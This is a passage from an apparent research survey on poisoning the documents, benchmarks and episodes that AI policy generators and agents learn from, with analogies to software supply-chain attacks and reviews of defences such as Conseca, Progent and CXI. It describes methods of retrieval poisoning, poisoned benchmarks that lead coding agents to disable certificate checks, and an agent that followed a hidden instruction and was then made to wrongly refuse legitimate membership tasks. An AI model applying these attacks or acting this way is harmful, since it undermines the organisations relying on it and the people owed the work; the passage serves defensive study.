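In the first set, nearly half of the store was false, a far larger share than in a company's document collection. The last row, MS-MARCO, is the most realistic, and it also helps to separate the two tests. The search returned at least one planted document for 66 percent of questions, and the answer changed for 61 to 63 percent. The model therefore nearly always adopted the false claim when it received a planted document, and most failures occurred because the search didn't return one.

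Real search systems can make that part harder. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many experiments search whole documents and pass the best matches straight to the model. Commercial systems usually search short passages, then use a second model, a reranker, to sort the results by how well they answer the question. When they added both steps to a system using GPT-4o, the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions fell from 88 to 13 percent. Splitting each poisoned document into passages had separated the text that matched the query from the text that carried the false answer.

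The protection didn't last once the attacker adapted. Nie and colleagues wrote documents in which each passage made sense alone and answered the question directly, which raised the attack's success rate to 92 percent. Four defences designed for such attacks lowered the rate to between 69 and 84 percent. The adapted attack required considerable technical effort and access to models similar to the target's. But a false requirement in a ticket may already have the necessary qualities, because a clear requirement is short, makes sense alone and specifies exactly who may do what.

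A majority of accurate passages doesn't reliably prevent an attack, either. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports high success rates for attacks in which only two of ten passages were false. Some filters flag documents that cluster unusually close to the expected question, since this can be a sign that they were planted. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes planted documents that avoid this pattern, and reports successful attacks against seven defences and five models, two of them proprietary.

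All of these systems answered factual questions, and the attacker knew the questions in advance. An attacker could probably guess the questions for a policy generator too, since any policy for a mail tool has to specify who may receive mail. In Lu and colleagues' study, the false material was disguised as an article announcing that a long-accepted fact had changed. That is a little odd for a fact, but much less so for a policy, because companies regularly revise their requirements and often explain why.

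### Benchmarks that teach an agent bad habits

Some coding agents improve themselves by attempting a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and then rewriting their own tools or standing instructions. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, gave three such agents a poisoned benchmark of only five tasks. Each task required fetching data from a test server with an untrusted security certificate, so the agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check. That is sometimes reasonable on a private test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker impersonate a website.

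Two of the agents wrote themselves an instruction to switch off the check. They then attempted ten ordinary tasks three times each and produced insecure code every time, while versions trained on a clean benchmark never did. In one of the two agents, a committee of three model reviewers had approved the change. The third agent's built-in instructions discouraged improvements that fit only one benchmark, and the attack worked only after the researchers altered those instructions. Even then, the attack failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models.

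Further training on clean tasks didn't remove the habit. A benchmark that specifically penalised it did help, but a defender could write one only after discovering the habit. The attack used only five poisoned tasks, but they were the whole of its benchmark. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of honest ones would have the same effect.

### A defence that learned too broad a rule

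The closest direct experiment on a policy is Noor and Jiang's study of SED (Self-Evolving Defense), a system that writes security rules from attacks it has observed. After each task, a judging model reviews what the agent did. If it finds harm, another model call writes a general rule to prevent the harm from recurring, and SED stores the rule for later tasks. SED is in effect a policy generator whose source documents are records of the agent's behaviour.

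The researchers put an agent that used a Nemotron model in a simulated Slack workspace and hid an instruction in content it would read. The agent followed the instruction and added an outsider to a private channel, which the judge correctly found harmful. A good rule would have forbidden membership changes prompted by untrusted content. SED wrote a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

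The researchers measured the damage by giving the agent five legitimate tasks involving invitations and channel membership, ten times each. With the poisoned episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 tasks, compared with 50 of 50 without it, and wrongly refused at least one task in every repetition. It still completed all the unrelated tasks. The original attack, which had worked in all six contexts when the agent had no defence, failed in all 60 attempts, so an administrator who checked only whether the defence stopped attacks would have missed the damage.

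The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a second batch of ten repetitions, the agent completed 52 percent of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36 percent in the first, but it again wrongly refused something in every repetition. More poisoned episodes didn't make the rule any broader, so the attacker needed only one. As the agent did more harmless work, its success rate recovered to 60 or 65 percent, but the rule still interfered with adding several people at once.

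The attack fails if the agent ignores the hidden instruction, because SED then has no harmful episode to learn from. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, did ignore it. This is a serious limit, and it fits the wider evidence that recent models resist hidden commands well. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also judged the episodes and wrote the rules for SED throughout the study, and it still drew too broad a rule from an accurate record despite its resistance to hidden commands.

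Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of corrupting the defence more directly, and all of them failed:

- **Copying the attacker's text into a rule.** SED summarised the episode as a defensive rule and left the text out.
- **Burying a good rule under many others.** SED selects rules by relevance, so it still found the right one.
- **Getting SED to merge related rules into an unsafe one.** SED kept the protection or strengthened it.
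- **Forging evidence of harm.** The researchers put false reports and audit logs in the material the agent read, but the judge accepted none of the ten.
- **Dividing a harmful act into innocent-looking steps.** The judge recognised the combined harm in all three tests.

The experiment is therefore evidence that one episode can make a policy too strict, but it gives no example of an attacker making one too loose. It covers one defence and mainly one kind of permission. The failed forgeries are also less reassuring about other generators, because SED's judge could dismiss a false report using a record of what the agent had actually done, while a generator that reads a ticket about a payroll contractor has nothing comparable to check it against.

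The defence sometimes learned bad rules with no attacker involved. The judge occasionally classified legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. SED could then write a rule against those actions. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, but an organisation that finds an over-strict rule can't assume that somebody planted it.

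### Two repairs

Noor and Jiang tested two ways of keeping new rules narrow. The first gives the model that writes the rule both the attack and a matched benign example, such as a user openly asking to add somebody to a channel. The benign example shows what the rule must not cover.

The other repair tests how broad a rule is before SED saves it. A model generates eight legitimate requests of the same general kind as the attack. Fixed code checks whether the rule depends on who made the request, and a model checks whether the rule would block any of the eight. If the rule is too broad, SED can rewrite it up to twice, and the new version must still detect the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were narrow enough from the start, rewriting fixed nine, and one stayed too broad.

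Both repairs recovered much of the lost work without letting the original attack through:

| Agent's model | Legitimate tasks completed, no repair | With a matched benign example | With the breadth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

(The second row counts only the two tasks that gpt-oss-120b could complete reliably without the poison.)

Neither repair is clearly better, because their ranking differs between the models and the samples are small. A practical advantage of the breadth test is that nobody has to choose the examples. Adding several people at once also succeeded more often with the breadth test, in 8 of 10 repetitions compared with 3 of 10 for the single matched example. The agent still refused in some cases where the rule was correctly worded, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

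*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence in which every stored lesson pairs requests to block with similar-looking requests to allow. The paper tests it against an attacker who could influence what the defence learned but couldn't edit its memory. With a poisoning rate of 20 percent, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent. In a separate test, the attacker tried to get harmful requests accepted, and the success rate rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent.

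The effect was small partly because the defence rarely used the poisoned entries. Its search returned them at most 7.5 percent of the time, and a relevance check then discarded more than a third of those. An attacker who could write directly into the memory did more damage, raising wrongful refusals to 32.1 percent. When Choi and colleagues gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search, the poisoned entries no longer appeared and refusals fell back to 10.8 percent.

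The two studies do not show that Membrane tolerates far more poison than SED, because Choi and colleagues measured refusals across a wide range of benign requests, while Noor and Jiang measured them on the tasks that the bad rule covered. A bad rule that barely changes the average refusal rate can still stop one department's work. In both studies, though, the poison increased wrongful refusals much more than it helped attacks succeed.

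### Why one false sentence is a large share

The quantities in these experiments vary enormously as shares of what each system learned from or read:

| Where the false material enters | Amount that worked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, for a simple fault | 250 documents | 0.00016% of the training text of the largest model |
| Document store | 1 or 2 documents per question | Roughly a fifth of the passages the model reads |
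| Benchmark of a self-modifying agent | 5 tasks | The whole benchmark |
| Self-learning defence | 1 episode | All the evidence for the rule it produced |

A generated policy belongs near the bottom of this table because it usually comes from little text. A false 100-character sentence would fill 5 percent of the 2,000-character limit in AWS's original generator. That is about 30,000 times the 250 documents' share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

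Even 5 percent understates the sentence's influence, because a policy generator turns each requirement into a rule instead of averaging its sources. Suppose the policy for the human-resources assistant comes from 60 requirements, one of which is the false ticket about the payroll contractor. The ticket is less than 2 percent of the requirements, but no other document mentions the contractor, so the generator bases its rule about the contractor on that ticket alone. Adding 600 honest requirements about other subjects wouldn't weaken the rule.

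A false ticket may fail if another document contradicts it. If the specification forbids mail to outside addresses, for example, the generator has to reconcile it with the ticket. But Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a model may well follow a false document presented as the latest update. The specification's prohibition is safer in a system such as AWS's, where prohibitions override permissions.

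Small inputs do help the defender in one way, because a person can check all of them. Someone can read 60 requirements in an afternoon and ask where each one came from, but nobody can read the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest of those models.

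## Do signatures and records of origin keep false documents out?

Signatures and records of origin keep out forged documents and most outsiders, but not false statements by people who have permission to write. A signature on the ticket about the payroll contractor would prove who filed it and that nobody had changed it since, but it wouldn't reveal that the contractor doesn't exist.

### What each method proves

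Software companies have long used signatures, pinned versions and records of origin to protect the programs they distribute. All three usually rely on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash.

- To make a digital signature, software combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.
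- A pinned version is a reference to one exact version of a file, usually by its hash. A program that checks the hash will use that version and no other.
- A provenance record lists where a file came from, who changed it and when. If a trusted system signs the record, nobody can quietly rewrite it later.

Signatures and provenance records can be valid even when a document's content is false. If an attacker with a valid account changes the documents *D* into *D′*, the signatures on *D′* are valid, and the provenance record correctly shows that the policy *P′* came from *D′*.

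### Genuine signatures on malicious software

In 2019, attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, a US software company, used to build its network-management program Orion. They inserted a back door while the build was running, and SolarWinds then signed the finished updates with its own key and released them in 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Customers who checked the signature could confirm that the updates came from SolarWinds, but the check could not reveal the back door.

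If a company signs its policy file after generation, the signature protects the file from later changes, but it also covers any bad rule the generator has already written.

In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a compression package that most versions of Linux include, had genuine signatures but contained a back door that could have given the attacker control of affected servers. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the package for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful fixes. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and later released both versions. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

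Better records of origin would have helped a little. Part of the malicious code was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository, so an automated build from the repository would have left it out. But Jia Tan could also change the repository, and could have added the missing part there at a greater risk of being noticed. Similarly, someone who writes accurate requirements for two years may well gain the right to approve them.

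### A standard with a suspected back door

Dual_EC_DRBG is closer to source poisoning, because the suspected fault was in a specification. It generates random numbers, which encryption programs need for secret keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST published it in a standard in 2006.

The standard specifies two points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Call the points *U* and *V*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of *sV*, and the x-coordinate of *sU* becomes its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *k* for which *U* = *kV*. They can recover *sV* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and then multiply it by *k*:

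*k*(*sV*) = *s*(*kV*) = *sU*

This gives them the next secret number, which lets them predict everything the generator will produce from then on. No published method makes it feasible to find *k*.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that such a number might exist, without accusing anyone of having it. In September 2013, The New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that same month and removed it from the revised standard completed in 2015. Researchers showed that the weakness can be exploited in practice by replacing *V* with a point of their own, for which they knew *k*, and breaking encrypted connections made by several common programs. Nobody has published *k* for the official points, and the researchers' work doesn't prove that the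 NSA knows it.

Conformance tests could not have exposed the problem. They compare a product's output with what the standard prescribes, so a product that implemented the standard faithfully passed. Likewise, a test that compares a generated policy with its specification will pass if both contain the same false requirement.

The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its ScreenOS firewall software, with its own point in place of the official *V*. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. Stephen Checkoway and other researchers compared old versions of the software and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's point in 2012. An attacker who knew the *k* for the new point could read traffic on customers' private networks. Juniper had intended a second generator to scramble the output, but a programming error skipped that step.

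The firewalls kept working normally, and Juniper shipped the altered value in its official releases for about three years. A false definition of "resolved" in the specification for the human-resources assistant could last as long, because it also changes one value and leaves everything else working.

### A pin that the agents didn't check

Pinning should at least guarantee that a program uses the version somebody reviewed. Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, pin them for this reason. In September 2026 the security firm AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four popular agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code without the user clicking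 on anything, and the pin would still appear intact.

A marketplace can't fully solve this, because the agent fetches the plugin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix inside the agent that checks which version is present and stops if it doesn't match the pinned one.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the flaw, so a company that uses the notes to decide whether to update could have missed it. Copilot had no reported fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users instead of fixing it.

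AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and so benefits from alarm about other marketplaces, but OpenAI's public change log confirms that the company added the missing check. The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, but AIR reports that attackers had already hijacked 925 agent skills, a similar kind of add-on, by taking over their repositories.

A policy generator could make the same mistake by requesting the approved version of a specification and trusting whatever it receives. It should hash the text it passes to the model and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. The enforcement code needs the same check when it loads the policy.

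### SLSA and in-toto

Two frameworks combine these methods. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well an organisation protects its software from tampering. The current version, 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), has one set of levels for building software and a new set for writing and reviewing source code. Sets for the build environment and for dependencies are still in development.

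SLSA's *Build* levels start with a provenance record of how a program was built. At level 2 a hosted build service signs that record, and at level 3 the service must also be hardened against tampering during the build. SLSA cites SolarWinds as an attack that the higher levels would have made more difficult. But the levels offer little protection against source poisoning, because the attacker changes the documents the policy generator reads and leaves the generator itself alone.

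The levels for source code are more relevant. The table gives the requirements in SLSA's *Source* specification, with a possible equivalent for the human-resources assistant's documents:

| Level | Requirement for source code | Equivalent for a specification or ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system | Each version has a permanent identifier |
| 2 | An unalterable history, with a record of who made each change and when | Every edit carries a verified name and date |
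| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own technical rules | Only a section's named owner can accept changes to it |
| 4 | Agreement of two trusted people to every change | The owner and a second person approve each edit |

A level covers only changes made after the organisation adopts it. If the false payroll requirement is already in the specification at that point, it remains in every later version. An organisation would need to review the existing text once before relying on the new controls.

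The other framework, in-toto, checks that the right people carried out each step of a process in the right order. A project's owner writes a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. According to in-toto, the software records the command and files involved whenever someone performs a step. in-toto's *Specifications* page lists version 1.0 as the stable release. It also lists version 1.1 as the latest version of a separate Attestation Framework, a standard format for verifiable claims about how software was produced.

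A layout for the human-resources policy might have five steps:

1. A member of staff edits the specification.
2. The section's owner and a second person approve the edit.
3. The generator reads the specification and writes the policy.
4. A security engineer approves the policy.
5. The enforcement code loads it.

If someone swapped the specification between steps 2 and 3, the hash of the file the generator read would differ from the hash of the approved file, and the check would fail. But if both approvers believed the payroll contractor was genuine, all five steps would pass. An earlier version of the in-toto specification explicitly excludes protection against someone who unwittingly introduces a flaw while following every step, and it assumes that no two developers are colluding or deceived.

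### Applying the same controls to documents

Software teams often treat documents as less dangerous than code. SLSA describes a team that requires two people to review every change except changes to documentation. An attacker gets a malicious program into the repository by disguising it as a help file. SLSA recommends removing the exception. The case for removing it is even stronger when a policy generator reads the documentation, because the attacker can then use an ordinary sentence instead of a program.

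Several of SLSA's detailed requirements for code review would solve problems with source documents:

- Approval applies to the final version. If somebody edits a ticket after its approval on Monday, the approval lapses, and the generator can't use the new text on Tuesday.
- Approval applies to one place. A paragraph that two people approved for a test system needs a new approval before anyone copies it into the live specification.
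- Reviewers must be able to see the change in a form they can understand. For a design document this includes the diagrams, since a generator may convert them into text and extract rules from them.
- The platform takes the author's name from the login, so an attacker can't file a ticket under a colleague's name without using the colleague's account.

SLSA also suggests optionally preserving the discussion around each change. If this were done for requirements, the record would show who asked for the payroll contractor's access and the reason they gave.

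SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review if no single person can influence its identity or its program code. An agent that updates the specification from tickets each week could meet that condition, since nobody can change its code alone, but anyone who files a ticket can influence what it writes. The definition is adequate for a robot that copies files but too weak for a language model. The safer rule, which SLSA gives elsewhere in its list of threats, is to require two human reviewers and not count the robot as either.

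The controls take time. If 400 people each edit two tickets a week, a company that applied level 4 to the entire tracker would need 800 reviews a week, each involving a second person. It would probably have to limit full approval to the few documents it generates policies from.

### Linking each rule to a sentence and its author

Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt already links rules to documents. The model must copy the exact source sentence for every rule and for every example that accompanies the rules. Kholkar and Ahuja call this "complete provenance", but their format has no field for who wrote the sentence or when.

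The best model, o1, copied fairly accurately. Its quotations matched the engineers' reference text exactly in 91.7 percent of cases for the human-resources assistant and 85.7 percent for the security centre. In the rest, one text contained the other, so o1 had probably copied a few words too many or too few. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had no exact matches for either. Ordinary code can catch invented or reworded quotations by searching the document for each quotation and rejecting any rule whose quotation is missing.

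A version control system can supply the missing author and date, but it normally credits each line to whoever last changed it. Someone who only reformats a paragraph then appears to be its author, and an investigator has to search further back in the history to find who first made the claim.

The links between rules and their source sentences can also break after the policy is generated. In Kholkar and Ahuja's system, a security engineer may edit the final prompt without changing the record of its origin. The policy in force can then contain a rule with no source sentence, or one whose meaning no longer matches its source sentence. A system that needs reliable links should require engineers to record each such edit as its own source document, with a name and a reason.

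Linking a rule to a single source sentence is often not enough, either. The rule that lets the assistant send resolved cases to the HR team comes from a legitimate sentence, even if a false definition elsewhere has widened "resolved" to include open cases. The link leads to that sentence and its honest author instead of the false definition. To expose the problem, the generator would have to link each rule to every definition it used.

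### Which writers the controls stop

Signatures and records of origin restrict outsiders the most. A stranger can still file an issue or send a false error report, but the generator ignores it until someone with authority adopts it. If the generator checks hashes, it also rejects copies of documents that were altered on a file server or in transit. Together, these controls would stop most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated through issue trackers and error logs, if an attacker aimed those attacks directly at a policy generator.

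A dishonest employee or contractor can no longer change the policy alone. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with access to the code redirected payments to their own account. A second reviewer could have caught that change because the money was obviously going to the wrong place. The payroll ticket is harder to judge, and the protection depends on the second reviewer's attention and knowledge. SLSA states that it doesn't address reviewers who fall for a deceptive change, reviewers who approve without reading, or two trusted people who collude.

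Signatures and approval rules only partly protect against stolen accounts. Many platforms automatically sign edits for whoever has logged in, so they would sign the attacker's edits too. A signing key on a physical device is safer, because a stolen password alone won't produce a signature, but it may not help if the attacker controls the employee's computer while the device is plugged in. With two-person approval, one stolen account shouldn't be enough to get a false document accepted, but it may be if the same employee also controls a robot account that can approve changes. SLSA warns about this loophole.

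Signatures offer the least protection when honest staff repeat an outsider's false claim. Suppose a customer-support employee reads an email about the payroll contractor, believes it, and pastes it into the specification. The employee's signature is genuine, and so is the approval of a colleague who assumes the employee checked the claim. The provenance record now names a trusted member of staff, which makes the claim look more reliable than it did in the email. An agent that summarises tickets can repeat outsiders' claims in the same way, but faster.

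Recording where the information came from, as well as who made the edit, would reduce this problem. Software can automatically log which tickets an agent read before it wrote a paragraph. People would have to add the reference themselves, and some will forget. An approver who sees that a new permission is based on one email from an unknown address at least has a reason to call the payroll department.

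### Finding bad rules after an attack

Records of origin are more dependable for cleaning up after an attack than for preventing one. If the enforcement log records which rule allowed the assistant to mail a case summary to the contractor, an investigator can trace that rule to the sentence it was generated from, and then to the sentence's author and approvers, even if they acted long ago.

The links can also be used to trace an edit to the rules it produced. Suppose the company learns that someone used an engineer's stolen account for two weeks in March. During that time the account made nine edits to a shared data-handling standard, and four of them became rules in three of the company's ten agents. The company can find those four rules with a short search of the links and suspend them that afternoon. Without links, it would have to read all ten policies and guess which rules came from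 the stolen account, or temporarily shut down every agent.

Suspending a rule isn't always safe. If the attacker replaced a broad ban on outside mail with a narrower one, suspending the narrower ban leaves no ban at all. The company should restore the last trusted wording and regenerate the affected part of the policy. This requires keeping old versions of both the documents and the policy.

Deletions are harder to trace because when an attacker removes a prohibition from the specification, the new policy contains no rule to follow back to its source. An investigator has to start from the document's history, list every sentence the stolen account removed, and check which rules disappeared from the next policy. This is a good reason to record links for old policies as well as the current one.

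Links between documents matter too, because a false claim may spread before anyone discovers it. If the summarising agent copied the payroll claim from the ticket into the specification, withdrawing the ticket leaves the copy in place, and the generator will write the same rule again on its next run.

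## Can the policy generator be limited in what it reads and what it may loosen?

Researchers have built systems with each of these limits, and both limits work against an outside attacker who interferes after a sound policy exists. A generator that reads only trusted material never receives the attacker's text, and one that needs approval to loosen a policy can't quietly add a permission. Neither limit helps much when a false statement is in a document the generator is supposed to read, especially if it was there when the generator wrote the first policy.

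### A generator that reads only trusted material

In Conseca, the system that Tsai and Bagdasarian tested on 20 office tasks, the agent reads whatever the task requires, including email from strangers, but a separate model writes the policy and receives only the user's request, the tool documentation and the trusted context.

For each tool, the generator decides whether the agent may use it for this request and which text patterns the values in a tool call must match, and it writes down its reasons. In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work email. The resulting policy lets the agent send mail from Alice's account to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting anything. Fixed code compares each tool call with the patterns. If the code blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

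In the 20-task test, the trusted context consisted of email addresses and mail categories, the names of files and folders, the username, and the date and time. It didn't include the text of emails, so the planted email about security flaws couldn't influence the policy. The agent finished an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca's policies and 14.0 with no policy. Some tasks failed because Conseca refused steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the researchers' simple agent often couldn't find another way.

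An agent can still be hijacked even if its policy generator is isolated. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could predict what Conseca will allow and combine several permitted steps to cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian themselves give a mild example in which one email is harmless but a flood of them is not. Isolation is still worth having because it keeps an attacker from writing the rules, but the rules may be loose enough to exploit.

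### The price of reading less

A generator that reads less context writes a less accurate policy. If Conseca's generator can read the company's address list, it can restrict mail to one team's address. Without the list, it may have to allow every address at the company. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so a developer should trust the list only if somebody monitors what goes into it. File names carry a similar risk in any folder where other people can save files.

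The approach doesn't work at all for some requests. For example, when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the generator can't determine which actions to allow because it can't read the email.

Sapien, a later system by Conseca's two authors and two colleagues, reduces this drawback by letting a policy refer to information that the generator has not read. The generator reads only the user's request and the tool documentation. For the refund to last week's payer, the policy can require the recipient and amount to match an entry in the transaction history, which the agent fetches later.

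Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. Agents completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy, depending on the model. To measure security, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any route to the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a plain list of allowed tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's policies ruled out 65 percent and the tool list 32 percent.

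Its failures are typical of a generator that doesn't read the data. In one, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury" and the rule required an exact match.

Sapien can also handle a request to do everything on a to-do list. The first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list and leaves a gap for the rest. After the agent fetches the list, the generator reads it and fills the gap with rules for those tasks. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is consistent with keeping hostile text away from the generator, because the user has delegated the request to the list. They concede that an attacker who can edit the list does not need prompt injection and "can simply write malicious tasks directly".

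A policy generator that reads tickets relies on them, for every rule it writes, as a record of what the organisation intends. Anyone who can file a ticket can add to that record.

### Where tickets and specifications fall

Conseca was designed for settings where trusted text, such as the user's request, is fairly easy to tell apart from untrusted text, such as a stranger's email. Tickets and design documents are harder to classify. They come from inside the organisation, mostly from people who mean well, and they contain the requirements the generator needs, but they may also include text from customers, contractors and agents.

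Tsai and Bagdasarian leave the boundary to the developer. For the human-resources assistant, that choice decides almost everything about how the false ticket fares:

| What the developer trusts | Effect of the false payroll ticket | What the policy loses |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and tickets | Becomes a rule | Nothing |
| Specification only | None, unless someone copies the claim into the specification | Requirements that exist only in tickets |
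| A short statement by the security team | None, unless the team believes the claim | Most of the detail, unless the team writes it out by hand |

The last choice is the safest, but it gives up most of the benefit of a generator, which is not having to write rules by hand. The middle one seems the best compromise for most companies, provided they control the specification much more strictly than the tracker.

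Even then, trusting whole documents is crude, because one specification might contain a paragraph by the head of compliance and another that an agent compiled from last week's tickets. A company could label each paragraph separately, but someone has to assign the labels. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven designs that enforce security outside the model, including Conseca. They found that all seven were vague about how text gets its first trust label, and they expect real deployments to fail at this point. One of the systems trusts unlabelled text by default. A policy generator should treat it as untrusted.

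Tool documentation needs a label too, because an outside company may have written it. Conseca and Sapien both trust it.

### Text that may inform an action but not authorise it

Excluding tickets entirely throws away useful facts. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a less drastic rule, under which text that an attacker might have written can inform an action but can't authorise it. The paper's system, CXI, applies this rule separately to each part of a tool call.

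Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The log can affect the agent's next action in three ways:

- It can supply one narrow value. Trusted code checks that a file path from the log is a real path in the project, then lets it fill the "file path" field and no other.
- The agent can quote it as evidence, for example in a comment. The quotation has no authority, and it counts as untrusted again if another agent reads it later.
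- It can influence larger content, such as a patch. Trusted code must then approve the exact change that the patch would make.

The log can't determine which tool the agent uses or serve as proof that somebody has approved the action. If the log contains the word "approved", the agent may quote it, but CXI rejects it in the approval field. The action also needs a separate permission, which the agent can use only for that exact action.

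CXI was tested on 400 coding episodes. The agents completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised value, change or action got through. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 produced output that the software couldn't parse, 61 had no authorisation for the proposed change, and 35 ran with authorisation but didn't solve the task. In a separate adversarial test in the same study, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and CXI stopped them all.

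Nobody seems to have applied CXI to a policy generator, but the rule fits well because CXI already treats a policy file as content whose exact effect needs approval. The generator could take the contractor's address from the payroll ticket and quote the ticket's stated reason to the approver. It could also draft the rule, but the new permission couldn't take effect without an approval that trusted code can look up, such as an entry in a system that ticket authors can't edit.

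This depends on CXI's rules about which fields need authority, and Santos-Grueiro admits that writing them "remains trusted work". An audit of the rules used in the study initially found 18 problems, half of them severe. They included approvals stated in ordinary language, a weakness that a false ticket could exploit. If a company also generated these rules from its tickets, false tickets could corrupt the rules too.

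### Comparing each new policy with the old one

The other limit restricts what the generator may change but not what it reads. In Progent, Shi and colleagues let a model write a first policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. Before a revision takes effect, a logic solver compares the two versions. A solver is a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. It doesn't use a language model, so prompt injection can't change how it compares the policies.

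If *P* is the current policy and *P′* the proposed one, Progent applies the new policy automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Here *A* is again the set of tool calls that a policy allows, so the condition holds only when a revision narrows the policy. Progent requires approval for any revision that adds a permission, even if it also removes a hundred.

Progent compares the old and new policies as logical formulas, because software can't list every possible tool call when an email can contain any text and a payment can be any amount. Each formula allows a call if no prohibition matches it and at least one permission does. For each tool, a solver searches for values that satisfy the new formula but not the old one. If a refund limit rises from 1,000 to 5,000 dollars, the solver can find an amount such as 2,000, which proves that the change is an expansion. If the solver can prove that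 no such values exist, the change is a narrowing.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes permissions to read mail and post to Slack, an expansion that needs approval. When the agent finds Alice's Slack name, the model limits posting to messages addressed to her, and Progent applies this narrowing at once. One of the messages the agent reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send mail, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

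Progent's condition is justified. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Answering Is Administering* that a system with no record of who wrote each rule can safely accept a change from a party it doesn't fully trust only if everything blocked before stays blocked.

### The check on the human-resources assistant

The simplified assistant has only 12 possible actions, and the intended policy allows two of them, so the check is easy to apply by hand.

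| Change in the documents | Allowed actions | New actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False exception for an outside auditor | 2 → 3 | Resolved cases to an outside address | Held for approval |
| False definition of "resolved" that includes open cases | 2 → 4 | Open cases to the owner and the HR team | Held for approval |
| Both falsehoods | 2 → 6 | Four | Held for approval |
| False ban on sending any records | 2 → 0 | None | Applied automatically |
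| Correction of the false ban | 0 → 2 | Both legitimate actions | Held for approval |

The check works particularly well against the false definition because the solver compares what the rules allow. It shows the two open-case actions as newly allowed, even though the sentence about sending resolved cases hasn't changed.

The solver can catch a changed definition only if the definition is part of the policy code, for instance as a list of case statuses. If the rule instead looks up in the case portal whether a case is resolved, someone can change what "resolved" means there without changing the policy, so the solver has no change to examine. There is also no policy change to examine if the policy allows access to everything in the portal and the company later moves its medical notes there.

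The check also requires a policy written in code. Kholkar and Ahuja's generator produces instructions for a language model that judges actions, and no solver can work out every action the model would approve given those instructions.

### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy generator. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks.

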